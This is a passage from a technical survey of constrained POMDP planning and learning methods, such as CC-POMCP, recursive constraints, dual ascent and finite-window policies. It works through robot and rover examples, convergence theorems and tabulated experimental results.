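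Monte Carlo tree search needs only a simulator that can produce a next state, an observation, a reward and a cost. Silver and Veness introduced the standard version for POMDPs, called POMCP, in 2010. POMCP builds a tree of possible future histories by running many simulations, each with four steps.

1. Draw a possible current state from the belief.
2. Move down the tree. At each history h, choose the action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + κ√(log N(h) / N(h, a)), and let the simulator produce the result.
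3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with a simple default policy.
4. Use the run's total reward to update the average Q(h, a) of every action along the path.

N(h) counts the simulations that passed through h, and N(h, a) counts how many of them chose a. The square-root term is an exploration bonus. After 1,000 simulations, an action tried 10 times has a bonus of 0.83κ and one tried 900 times has a bonus of 0.09κ, so the search keeps returning to rarely tried actions but chooses promising ones most often.

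The averages converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, point out that POMCP has no guarantee for a finite number of simulations. They replace the logarithm in the bonus with a power of N(h) and prove a bound for the modified algorithm. After n simulations, the estimated value of the current belief is too high by more than z·n^(η−1) with probability at most βz^(−ξ). The same bound applies to estimates that are too low. The constant η is at least 1/2, so the error bound shrinks no faster than 1/√n.

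This result covers problems without budgets. It assumes bounded rewards and finitely many possible observations after each action, none of them arbitrarily unlikely. The constant β also depends on the gap between the best action and the second best. This causes difficulty in constrained problems, where two actions often tie at the right multiplier and the gap is then zero.

### Adding a multiplier to the search

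*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) combines POMCP with a Lagrange multiplier. The resulting algorithm, cost-constrained POMCP (CC-POMCP), keeps two averages for every action in the tree, Q_R for reward and Q_C for cost. With a single budget d, it works as follows.

1. Run one simulation as in POMCP, but choose actions by Q_R(h, a) − λQ_C(h, a) plus the exploration bonus.
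2. Find the action a that currently looks best at the root h₀, and change λ to λ + α(Q_C(h₀, a) − d), where α is a step size that shrinks over time. Keep λ between 0 and a fixed cap.
3. Repeat until the time for this decision runs out.
4. Collect the root actions whose values at the final λ nearly tie. Randomise among them so that the expected cost equals d, or comes as close to it as possible.
5. Take the chosen action, receive the real observation, compute the remaining budget and start again.

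Steps 1 and 2 are the dual subgradient method with one simulation in place of a complete POMDP solution. Step 4 adds the randomisation that a converged multiplier does not provide. Suppose the junction robot has read "occupied" and has a remaining budget of 0.105. At λ = 1.58, crossing and staying tie. Crossing has an expected cost of 0.632, so the robot crosses with probability 0.105/0.632 = 1/6, the same probability as in the optimal policy for a budget of 0.1.

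For step 5, let π(a) be the probability with which the root policy chose action a, and c(a) the immediate expected cost of a. The new budget in the published pseudocode is

d′ = [ d − π(a) c(a) − Σ π(a′) Q_C(h₀, a′) ] / (γ π(a)),

where the sum covers the actions that the agent might have drawn but did not. If the agent was certain to choose a, this is the running allowance from earlier, (d − c(a))/γ. Otherwise the budget also reflects the draw. Suppose d = 1, γ is close to 1, and the agent tosses a coin between a free action and one with a total expected cost of 2, of which 0.5 is immediate. If it draws the costly action, its remaining budget is (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5. The budget has gone up because the plan already allowed for the free half of the draw.

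### What the convergence theorem covers

Under several assumptions, Lee and colleagues prove that the multiplier eventually moves in the right direction, except possibly when the policy that is optimal for the current multiplier has a cost very close to the budget. As the number of simulations t goes to infinity, with probability one, either the search correctly judges whether that policy is over or under budget, or the policy's cost is within M log t / t of the budget for some constant M.

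- The multiplier changes only after a growing number of simulations, and the planner discards the search tree after every change.
- The error in every cost estimate at the root shrinks at least as fast as M log t / t.
- Rewards are bounded and some policy meets the budget with a known margin, which sets the cap on λ.
- Actions and observations are discrete, and the simulator matches the real world.

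The published pseudocode doesn't satisfy the first assumption, since it updates λ after every simulation and keeps the tree. The second is harder to justify. Tree search is known to converge on the value it maximises, here reward minus λ times cost, but two policies can have the same value and very different costs. At λ = 1.58, always crossing the junction and crossing only on "clear" have the same value, but their costs are 0.30 and 0.06, and the search need not settle on either policy. The assumption is therefore weakest at the multiplier the algorithm is meant to find.

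Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't bound the cost of what the agent does after a finite search. Finite-sample guarantees are rare in this area, but *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) provides one for limits on tail risk.

### How well it works in practice

The evidence for CC-POMCP is good, though mostly experimental. On the prize problem of Kim and colleagues, where the best policy acts immediately with probability 0.95, the algorithm converged to this optimal randomized policy. A simpler search that excluded any action whose estimated cost exceeded the budget found only the best deterministic policy.

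Lee and colleagues also tested CC-POMCP on Rocksample, in which a rover on a grid checks rocks, collects the good ones and leaves. The cost budget was 1. On a 5 × 5 grid with 7 rocks, CC-POMCP earned a reward of 11.36 at a cost of 0.79, while Poupart and colleagues' linear programme earned 12.77. On a 7 × 7 grid with 8 rocks, CC-POMCP earned 9.36 at a cost of 0.56, while the linear programme failed to find a feasible policy in ten minutes. CC-POMCP also stayed within budget on a 15 × 15 grid with 7.4 million states, at a cost of 0.69.

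The last test was the video game Pong, where the agent could see the full state and moving the paddle away from the centre incurred a cost.

| Budget | Average cost | Average score, agent to opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 133.0 | 21.0 to 0.0 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 20.7 to 1.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 20.7 to 2.8 |
| 30 | 30.4 | 13.2 to 13.2 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 2.2 to 20.1 |

In the middle rows, the agent used almost exactly its budget. At the tightest budget, it exceeded the limit by about a quarter and still lost nearly every point, a kind of failure that an asymptotic theorem can't rule out.

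### Continuous actions and observations

When observations are continuous, a simulator almost never produces the same one twice, so an ordinary search tree would never grow past its first level. Jamgochian and colleagues combine CC-POMCP with progressive widening, which adds a new branch at a node only while the number of branches is at most kNᵅ, where N is the number of visits. With k = 1 and α = 1/2, a node with 100 visits has about ten branches, and later simulations must revisit them.

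The main test is a robot on a line that starts near position 2 and knows its position only roughly. It can find its position accurately near 10, but there is a cliff at 12. A step of +10 is risky, while +5 is safe because the robot can still correct its course. The ordinary search nevertheless estimated a cost of 0.32 for +5, against a budget of 0.1, because it averaged over everything it had tried after that step, including steps over the cliff that the robot would never choose.

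Jamgochian and colleagues therefore add an option that passes only the lowest cost among the next actions up the tree. With this option, the estimate for +5 fell to 0, and the search chose that action. But the option can also underestimate cost. Staying is always the lowest-cost action at the junction, so a robot deciding whether to drive there would count the trip as free of risk even if it planned to cross on arrival.

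All three of their algorithms kept the average cost within 0.1 on this problem, but their rewards ranged from −6.5 to 51.9. They do not prove that the algorithms converge, and they warn that progressive widening can miss high-cost parts of the tree.

### When re-planning undoes an optimal plan

Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: if a plan is optimal, then after the first few steps, the rest of it is still optimal for the situation the agent has reached. An agent without a budget can therefore re-plan at any step and still make the same decisions, apart from ties and approximation errors.

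With a budget, the guarantee depends on what limit the agent uses when it re-plans. Suppose the junction robot has a budget of 0.06 and plans before taking its reading. The optimal plan is to cross on "clear" and stay on "occupied", which earns 0.62 at an expected cost of exactly 0.06. Now suppose the robot re-plans after the reading and applies the full budget of 0.06 to its new belief.

- After "clear", crossing has an expected cost of 0.097, so the robot may cross only with probability 0.06/0.097 = 0.62.
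- After "occupied", crossing has an expected cost of 0.632, so the robot may cross with probability 0.06/0.632 = 0.095.

The expected reward is 0.62 × 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.095 ≈ 0.42, about a third less than before. The expected cost is still 0.06, so the robot earns less reward without having fewer collisions on average. It also now crosses after some "occupied" readings, which it never did under the original plan.

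The agent can keep to its original plan when it re-plans if each observation has its own budget, equal to the expected cost of the rest of the plan after that observation. In this example, the budget is 0.097 after "clear" and 0 after "occupied". The rest of an optimal plan is always optimal for this budget, because any better continuation with the same cost would improve the whole plan. Lee and colleagues recommend this rule in their text, where the agent takes the budget from the matching node of its search tree. However, the formula in their pseudocode gives every observation the same budget, and with it the robot at this junction would earn 0.42. How well the rule in the text works depends on how often the search visited the matching node, and with continuous observations there may be no such node.

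*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Ho and colleagues, argues that the plan itself may be the problem. In the example of the rover and two tunnels, the optimal plan is to enter tunnel A and continue even after finding signs of rocks, which raise the expected cost from 5 to 8. The rover continues even though it has not yet incurred any cost and a lower-cost alternative is available. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. It satisfies the CPOMDP's constraint because the average cost over all runs is still 5. Restricting the rover to deterministic policies doesn't remove it, because the optimal plan in this example is already deterministic.

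Re-planning with the remaining budget of 5 makes the rover turn away from the rocks, but by then it has passed up the safer tunnel. In experiments, a column-generation planner earned 12.00 when it kept to its original plan but only 6.12 when it re-planned at every step. Choosing tunnel B at the start would have earned 10. The rover did worse because it made its first choice without accounting for how it would choose later.

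### A limit at every later belief

The recursive constraints introduced earlier make the first plan and the later ones obey the same rule. In the resulting recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP), a policy is admissible only if

W(hₜ) + γᵗ V_C(bₜ) ≤ d

for every history hₜ that the policy can reach. W(hₜ) is the discounted expected cost of the steps so far, and V_C(bₜ) is the expected cost from now on. The rover may not continue into the rocks, because 0 + 8 exceeds 5. It therefore takes tunnel B from the start.

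The constraint still limits expected costs under the agent's belief. A run can go over budget because the agent was unlucky about the hidden state, but the agent may no longer choose an action that it expects to take it over budget. At the junction, this limit is stricter than re-applying the budget with random choices, because once the robot has drawn the action "cross" after a "clear" reading, its expected cost is 0.097, however unlikely the draw was.

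| Rule | Reward with a budget of 0.06 | Reward with a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One budget for the whole plan | 0.62 | 0.683 |
| Full budget again after the reading | 0.42 | 0.680 |
| Recursive constraint | 0 | 0.62 |

The reward lost by using a stricter rule can change sharply with the budget. Raising the budget from 0.06 to 0.1 lets the robot cross freely after "clear" under all three rules.

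Besides showing that deterministic policies suffice, Ho and colleagues prove three results, all for limits that apply at every future step.

1. Bellman's principle holds when the state consists of the belief and the running allowance.
2. Repeated dynamic-programming updates converge to the optimal reward from a suitable starting point. That starting point must already identify every pair of belief and allowance from which no admissible policy exists.
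3. If their search algorithm stops, its policy is admissible and within ε of the optimal reward.

The condition on the starting point is hard to check, since finding out whether an admissible policy exists can be as hard as solving a POMDP. The ARCS algorithm handles this conservatively by first computing a policy that keeps the cost as low as possible. It then grows a tree of beliefs and allowances and uses the low-cost policy beyond the edge of the tree. At each edge node, it calculates how many steps that policy is certain to stay within the allowance. If the policy costs at most 0.1 per step, the allowance is 1 and γ = 0.95, it is certain to do so for 13 steps. If the allowance is 2 or more, the policy stays within it indefinitely, because its total discounted cost can't exceed 0.1/0.05 = 2.

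ARCS stops when every edge node under its chosen policy is safe forever and its upper and lower bounds on the reward are within ε of each other. It may never stop, because its safety test can be too conservative. It also runs entirely offline and handles only one cost.

The table compares ARCS with column generation on six problems. The figures in brackets are the share of runs in which the running allowance fell below zero.

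| Problem | Column generation, planned once | Column generation, re-planned at every step | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover with two tunnels | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Finding a tiger behind a door | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| Rocksample, 4 × 4, 4 rocks | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Rocksample, 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Rocksample, 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
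| Three tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The percentages count breaches of the recursive limit, not of the original budget, which the column-generation policies generally met on average. Re-planning lowered the reward on five of the six problems, and on the smallest Rocksample it also made breaches more common. ARCS never breached the limit, but it lost anywhere from almost none to well over a third of the reward. ARCS also doesn't scale as well as CC-POMCP. On an 11 × 11 Rocksample, its policy after five minutes drove straight to the exit without touching a rock.

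### A separate multiplier for each history

CC-POMCP uses one multiplier for the whole tree. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* that this can make the search miss the best plan. In their toy problem, which has a budget of 1, the agent first chooses between a cautious branch and a bold one, and the bold branch splits into a risky option and a moderate one. The moderate option is the best within the budget. A high multiplier leads the search to the cautious branch and a low one leads it to the risky option, so it hardly explores the moderate one.

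Suppose the cautious, moderate and risky options have rewards of 1, 4 and 10 and costs of 0, 1 and 2. The risky option maximises reward minus λ times cost when λ is below 4.5, and the cautious option does when λ is above 4.5. The moderate option never does. Choosing between the other two with a fair coin gives an expected reward of 5.5 at an expected cost of 1, which beats the moderate option's reward of 4 at the same cost. Under the Slater condition, strong duality guarantees that if no single multiplier can select a plan, that plan is not optimal once the agent may randomise. The toy problem therefore supports using separate multipliers only if the agent must act deterministically, the limit should apply on every branch, or the search is too short to get the randomisation right.

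The modified algorithm starts each history with its parent's multiplier, then adjusts it separately for that history. It raises the multiplier when the estimated cost from that history exceeds the running allowance and lowers it otherwise. Since the allowance is the same after every observation, this also moves the problem towards a recursive constraint. Stocco and colleagues note that their method could serve as an online planner for RC-POMDPs.

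They report experiments and no proofs.

| Problem | Budget | Average reward, before and after | Average cost, before and after | Runs over budget, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.9 | −4.83, −16.17 | 0.66, 0.30 | 59%, 27% |
| Robot near a cliff | 0.1 | 30.3, 28.0 | 0.092, 0.017 | 10%, 2% |
| Underground carbon storage | 0 | 3.90, 3.93 | 0.001, 0.001 | 80%, 90% |

On the first two problems, far fewer runs went over budget. But the original algorithm's average cost was already within budget on both, so by the CPOMDP's standard the original did better on the tiger problem, where it earned much more. The third comparison used only ten runs, so the difference between 80% and 90% is a single run. The clearest gain was in the search. Near the cliff, the share of simulations that tried the best first step rose from 49% to 63%, and the robot chose that step in 82% of runs instead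 of 65%. Stocco and colleagues warn that convergence may take longer because every multiplier has to settle separately.

### Removing unsafe actions during the search

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, by Zhitnikov and Indelman, uses no multipliers. It requires that, with probability one, the current state is safe with probability at least δ under every belief the agent reaches. With δ = 0.9, the junction robot could cross after "clear", because the junction is then free with probability 0.903, but not after "occupied".

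Whenever a simulation produces a belief that fails the test, the planner deletes the action that led to it and subtracts that action's contribution from the averages and visit counts of every earlier node. This removes the distortion Jamgochian and colleagues found, in which actions the agent would never take inflate the estimates. The planner also tests the belief after each action but before the observation. That belief is an average over all possible observations, so it can reveal a danger that does not appear in the few sampled observations.

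"Anytime" means that the user can stop the search at any moment and the remaining tree will contain no action that has failed the test. This guarantee covers only the beliefs the search has sampled. By the convergence theorem, the estimated values also converge to the optimum of the constrained problem, and the probability of a given error falls exponentially in a power of the number of visits. The proof requires bounded rewards and a positive chance of sampling a nearly optimal action. The robot's motion noise must also be bounded for the constraint to remain feasible in the limit, because otherwise every action would eventually produce an unsafe belief. The theorem covers a variant with a different exploration bonus and no default policy at the end of each simulation, but the experiments used the simpler version.

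In those experiments, the baseline was the dual-ascent method of Jamgochian and colleagues with a budget of zero. On a problem with a cliff and a pit, with only 15 simulations per decision, the baseline collided in 16 of 70 runs. The pruning method never collided, but it earned less reward (−115 against −76). On a robot-vacuum problem with 1,000 simulations, neither method collided, but the baseline moved as far as it could from the danger zone and never reached its goal. A budget of zero is hard for any multiplier method because the best multiplier may be infinite.

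As with the moment-by-moment safety filters described earlier, safety at each belief doesn't guarantee safety over a whole run. In a mapping task with δ = 0.8, the robot collided in 40% of runs. In a puck-pushing task with δ = 1, there were no collisions in 20 runs, but the puck never reached the goal.

### One budget or a limit at every belief?

A single budget fixed at the start suits a designer who cares about the total cost. For example, a regulator that caps a radio's collision rate wants few collisions overall, regardless of which readings preceded them. A single budget lets the agent take its risks where they earn the most reward. Stricter rules may lower the reward without lowering the expected cost, as re-applying the budget of 0.06 did.

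Recursive limits can also make information harmful. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and the junction robot can choose whether to take a reading. Without a reading, crossing has an expected cost of 0.3, which the recursive constraint allows, and the robot earns 1. With a reading, the robot must stay whenever it sees "occupied", so it earns 0.62 on average. The robot therefore earns more by ignoring its sensor, even though the reading would reduce its risk of a collision from 0.30 to 0.06. Under a single budget, free information never lowers the best reward, because the agent can disregard it.

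The case for recursive limits is strongest when a warning obliges the agent to respond. Someone standing at the junction after an "occupied" reading is no safer because the robot is careful elsewhere, and an operator would find it hard to defend a robot that drove on because other runs had carried little risk. Recursive limits also produce deterministic policies, and they suit an agent that will re-plan with its remaining allowance anyway.

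It also matters whether there will be enough runs for the low-cost ones to balance the high-cost ones. A company with a thousand delivery robots will see both kinds, and its total cost will be close to the expected total. The operator of a single rover gets one run. If that rover finds signs of rocks, the low cost of the runs in which it would have found none does not offset any damage to its wheels.

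## What can be guaranteed when the model must be learned?

The planners described so far had either a full model of the problem or a simulator that matched it. An agent with neither must learn from experience, and can discover an action's cost only by taking it. In the worst case, it needs exponentially many episodes to learn a good policy, even without a budget. Zaccaria and colleagues avoid this by assuming that old information soon stops mattering. They then bound both the reward the agent loses and how far it exceeds its budget after any finite number of iterations, and they know of no earlier such result for CPOMDPs. But the assumption is stronger than it looks, and the bound is too loose to certify a policy even on a grid of 49 cells.

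### Why learning can take exponentially long

The standard hard case is a combination lock. At each of H − 1 steps the agent chooses one of A actions, and every observation looks the same. Only one sequence opens the lock, and the agent finds out at step H whether it entered that sequence. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares this to a row of A^(H−1) slot machines of which one pays out. With A = 4 and H = 20, there are 4¹⁹ ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ sequences to try.

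Such a lock needs only two hidden states, one for an entry that is correct so far and one for an entry that contains a mistake. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) uses this construction to prove that the number of samples must grow exponentially. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) builds a modified lock into problems whose observations reveal something about the state. A planner with the model could read the combination off the transition function, so the difficulty here comes entirely from learning.

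The lock is hard because a mistake at the first step still matters at the last one, and no observation in between reveals it. If the agent could always get nearly as much information from its recent observations and actions as from its full history, it could learn from short stretches of experience.

### Treating recent history as the state

A finite-window policy uses only the last l + 1 observations and the l actions between them, or fewer at the start of an episode. Zaccaria and colleagues treat each such window as a state of a CMDP. They give each window a belief, computed as if the episode had begun where the window begins. They then average the reward, the cost and the probability of the next observation over that belief, as in the exact construction with full histories.

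The belief computed from a window is usually slightly wrong because it ignores everything that happened before the window. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) describes the same method as starting every window from one fixed belief, whatever the agent believed at that point.

To control the error, Zaccaria and colleagues assume uniform filter stability. Take any two histories, with beliefs b and b̃, and add the same action and observation to both. The new beliefs b′ and b̃′ must satisfy

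‖b′ − b̃′‖ ≤ (1 − κ) ‖b − b̃‖

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. The distance here is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. After a window with l shared actions and observations, the window's belief is therefore within (1 − κ)ˡ of the true one.

This turns into an error in total reward or cost as follows.

1. Within one step, the expected reward and cost are wrong by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ, and so are the probabilities of the next observation when their errors are added up.
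2. A wrong observation probability can affect everything that follows, which is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). The combined error per step is then at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ).
3. Adding up these errors over a discounted run divides by 1 − γ once more.

The result is

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)².

Every window policy's reward and cost in the real problem are within δ(l) of their values in the window model. Conversely, for every policy that uses the full history, there is a window policy whose reward and cost in the window model are within δ(l) of the history policy's reward and cost in the real problem. The proof of this second statement runs the history policy in an auxiliary model where only the window affects rewards and transitions, then matches visit counts as in the earlier proof for belief policies.

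### Tightening the budget

A policy that exactly meets the budget d in the window model may exceed it in the real problem by up to δ(l). Giving the window model the smaller budget d′ = d − δ(l) prevents this, because every policy that meets d′ in the model meets d in the real problem.

Tightening lowers the reward, and it can also leave no feasible policy. If some policy in the real problem has a margin ξ below the budget (the Slater condition), the window model has a margin of at least

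ξ′ = d′ − d + ξ − δ(l),

which has to be positive. With the full tightening, this requires ξ > 2δ(l). Safe learning in fully observed problems involves the same trade. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) tightens the estimated constraint to get strict feasibility, and loosens it when a small violation is acceptable.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm starts with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability and a multiplier λ of zero. Each iteration has three steps.

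1. Estimate the current policy's total cost, and the value of every action in every window when each unit of cost has the price λ.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(η₁ × its estimated value), and rescale the probabilities in each window to sum to 1.
3. Change λ by η₂ times the estimated excess over d′, keeping it between 0 and 2/(ξ′(1 − γ)).

Suppose the estimates in step 1 are wrong by at most e on average. After N iterations, with step sizes proportional to 1/√N, the average reward of the N policies falls short of the best history-dependent policy's reward by at most

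2δ(l) + [d − d′ + δ(l)]₊ / ((1 − γ)ξ′) + 2(ξ′ + 1)e / ((1 − γ)ξ′) + a term of order 1/√N.

Their average cost exceeds the budget by at most

[d′ − d + δ(l)]₊ + 2(ξ′ + 1)e + a term of order 1/√N.

The error from truncating the history shrinks geometrically as the window grows, and the error from stopping early shrinks like 1/√N. With the full tightening, the first term of the cost bound is zero. These guarantees hold on average over the iterates, so they don't cover the final policy.

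The proof first replaces the real problem with the window model, which introduces an error of δ(l) per policy. In the window model, step 2 is a no-regret method, so over N iterations it does nearly as well in each window as the best fixed choice of action. The policies' average Lagrangian value is therefore close to the optimum. Summing the changes to λ then bounds the sum of two terms, the average reward shortfall and the average excess cost multiplied by the multiplier's cap. Because the cap is at least twice the optimal multiplier, this bound limits the excess cost by the same argument as for exponentiated-gradient updates.

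### How much experience the estimates take

The theorem does not specify how the agent gets its estimates. Zaccaria and colleagues work out one option, temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the last window and action towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next window.

TD learning assumes that the data come from a Markov process, but windows of a POMDP's history don't form one. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, showed for problems without budgets that this mismatch adds an error that also shrinks geometrically as the window grows. Apart from fixed errors and logarithmic factors, their algorithm's total loss over T steps is of order T^(3/4), so its average loss falls like T^(−1/4).

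The result with a budget has the same rate. For a fixed window, reducing both the reward shortfall and the excess cost to ε takes a number of interactions of order

(ε − F)^(−4),

again ignoring logarithms. This is the product of about (ε − F)^(−2) iterations and about (ε − F)^(−2) interactions in each. Halving ε − F takes 16 times as much experience. F is a floor that depends on the window and on the features used to represent values. More data can't lower it, and for any ε at or below F there is no guarantee.

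This result also assumes coverage, meaning that the estimates converge at the stated rate for every policy the algorithm produces. The agent has to keep trying an action to learn what it does, and step 2 doesn't ensure this. Suppose one action's estimated value is always 1 lower than another's. With four actions, 10,000 iterations and the step size used in the main experiments, the ratio of the worse action's probability to the better one's falls to e^(−166), so the agent has effectively stopped trying the worse action. Zaccaria and colleagues state that their sample bound is conditional on coverage, and leave finding conditions that guarantee it to later work.

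Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, get coverage by choosing every action at random. Their method estimates a model by counting how often one window follows another, then plans in that model. For a fixed window length, it needs about ε^(−2) interactions, which is the best possible rate even when the agent sees the state, but the window length limits how small ε can be. The constrained algorithm could reuse one batch of random data in every iteration, so the ε^(−4) rate may be avoidable.

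Random exploration can exceed the budget, however. At the original junction, a robot that crosses half the time, whatever its sensor reads, has an expected cost of 0.15, above the budget of 0.1. The theorem bounds the excess cost of the policies that the algorithm produces, not that of a separate random policy used to collect data.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, measure this difference for fully observed problems in which the agent must also learn its features. Over K episodes, the total excess cost of the policies their method returns is at most of order √K. For the policies it runs, which include exploration, the bound is of order K^(3/4) at the best balance they find. They add that neither bound implies safety in each episode during learning.

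### A test on a small grid

Zaccaria and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid. The robot starts in the middle of the left edge, and the goal is on the opposite side. It earns 1 for every step at the goal, which it never leaves once it arrives, and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe cell. Its chosen move succeeds with probability 0.7; otherwise it makes a random move. It observes one of five labels ("safe", "edge", "near-hazard", "unsafe" or "goal") instead of its position, and 10% of the time the label is random. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 0.692.

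The reference policies used for comparison were computed with full knowledge of the model. The constrained policy for the hidden-state problem is a mixture of policies from SARSOP, the solver that samples beliefs.

| Reference policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, with the budget | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Hidden state, no budget | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Visible state, with the budget | 4.162 | 0.692 |

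Not seeing the state therefore lowers the reward by about 0.74, and the budget lowers it by about 0.47 when the state is hidden.

The learning runs used window lengths from 0 to 4 and up to 10,000 iterations. In the main runs, the algorithm computed values exactly in the window model, which removes estimation error. Zaccaria and colleagues then measured the resulting policies' average performance in the real problem over 20,000 episodes per setting. The results after 10,000 iterations were as follows.

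| Window length l | Number of windows | Average reward | Average cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 105 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2,105 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 42,105 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 842,105 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

Longer windows improved both reward and cost, as the theory predicts. But even with the longest window, the average cost was 0.929, about a third over budget. The reward of 3.329 is close to the reference value of 3.426 partly because the policies exceeded the cost budget. Mixing the two hidden-state reference policies to reach the same cost would give a reward of about 3.61.

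The main runs did not tighten the budget because κ was unknown. In a separate test with a window of three, tightening the budget to as low as 0.336 lowered both the real cost and the reward. The theorem's step sizes also reduced the violation further, but they made learning very slow. At 1,000 iterations, the theorem's policy step size is about 400 to 3,000 times smaller than in the main runs.

Another set of runs used TD estimates instead of exact values. Each iteration simulated 64 trajectories of 100 steps, for a total of 64 million steps over 10,000 iterations, for a robot with 49 possible positions. Both reward and cost were generally somewhat worse than with exact values.

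### How informative is the bound?

Suppose κ = 0.5 on this grid, so that each step at least halves the distance between any two beliefs. With γ = 0.9, δ(l) is 200 × 0.5ˡ. For a window of length 4, this bound is 12.5, which is larger than any possible error because no policy's total reward or cost can exceed 10. δ(l) first falls below 0.1 at length 11. There are about 10¹⁵ possible windows of that length, and the policy must store separate action probabilities for each.

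Because rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, a sharper version of the proof would halve δ(l), but this would shorten the window by only one step. For problems without budgets, the corresponding bound of Anjarlekar and colleagues is 8.45 at a window of 4 and 0.097 at a window of 11.

A budget makes the requirement much stricter, because the reward bound divides by (1 − γ)ξ′. In the window-three model, the lowest-cost policy was about 0.475 below the budget. If the real margin ξ is similar, the fully tightened problem is guaranteed to be feasible only with a window length of at least 10. At length 11, the truncation terms allow a reward loss of about 7.2, roughly twice the best achievable reward. They fall below 0.1 at length 17, where there are about 7 × 10²² possible windows.

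The iteration terms are just as loose. With ξ′ = 0.475, exact estimates and no truncation error, the bounds after 10,000 iterations are about 74 for reward and 3.6 for cost. Reducing the reward bound to 0.1 would take more than five billion iterations.

The algorithm did far better than this in the experiments, so the constants reflect a worst-case proof more than the method's real behaviour. The theorem supports the claim that longer windows and more iterations reduce the errors at known rates, but an operator can't yet use it to guarantee that a particular robot will stay within its budget.

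### When does old information fade?

Zaccaria and colleagues suggest checking filter stability with a condition from McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*. The Dobrushin coefficient of a table of probabilities is the smallest overlap between any two of its rows:

δ(K) = min over x and y of Σ_z min(K(x, z), K(y, z)).

It is 1 if all rows are the same and 0 if two rows have nothing in common. McDonald and Yüksel prove that the average distance between two beliefs shrinks at every step by a factor of at most

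(1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(O)),

where T is the transition table and O the observation table. With several actions, δ(T) is the lowest coefficient for any of them, and the result then holds for every policy. If δ(T) is above 1/2, the filter is stable whatever the sensor.

The first factor is at most 1, because random transitions can reduce the difference between two beliefs but not increase it. The second is at least 1, because an observation can increase that difference. Suppose a van may block the junction and comes or goes with probability 0.2 at each step. With the usual sensor, which is right 80% of the time, both coefficients are 0.4 and the product is 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, which just meets the condition. If the van comes or goes with probability 0.1, the product is 1.28 and the condition fails.

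The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and poor sensors satisfy it more easily than good ones. A perfect sensor corrects any wrong belief at once, yet it has δ(O) = 0, the worst value for meeting the condition. McDonald and Yüksel point this out and attribute it to a loose step in their proof.

This condition also does not guarantee the assumption in the theorem. McDonald and Yüksel bound the distance between beliefs averaged over observations, whereas uniform filter stability requires the distance to shrink after every observation. Suppose the van comes or goes with probability 0.1 at each step, the junction is known to be free at the start, and the robot's only sensor is an alarm that sounds with probability 0.09 if the van is there and 0.01 if it isn't. The product is 0.8 × 1.08 = 0.864, so the condition holds. The robot's belief in a van is 0 at the start and 0.093 after one quiet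 step. If the alarm sounds next, a belief of 0 becomes 0.5 and a belief of 0.093 becomes 0.655, so the distance between them grows from 0.093 to 0.155.

Jordan and Kamgarpour offer another route, stating that uniform filter stability holds whenever every transition has probability at least α and every observation at least β, with κ = Sαβ for S hidden states. Their test problem is a counterexample. It has two states that switch with probability 0.05 and a probing action that identifies the state correctly with probability 0.975. Starting from even odds, one probe that points to state 2 leaves a belief of 0.025 in state 1, and two such probes leave 0.002. If the next probe points to state 1, these beliefs become 0.753 and 0.681. The distance between them more than triples, although the proposition implies that it must shrink.

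The proof shows that any two updated beliefs overlap by at least Sαβ. This doesn't by itself imply that the distance between beliefs shrinks, as it would for a linear update, because Bayes' rule is nonlinear: it divides by the probability of the observation.

The truncation proof can probably be repaired. McDonald and Yüksel quote an older bound for strongly mixing transitions that holds for every sequence of observations and allows the distance to grow temporarily. For the probing problem, it limits the distance after m steps to about 35 × 0.9^(m−1) times the initial distance. The truncation proof uses filter stability only to bound the distance at the end of a window, so a bound of this form would suffice, with a larger constant in δ(l). The older bound also decays faster, with a factor of 0.9 per step rather than the 0.9975 implied by Sαβ = 0.0025.

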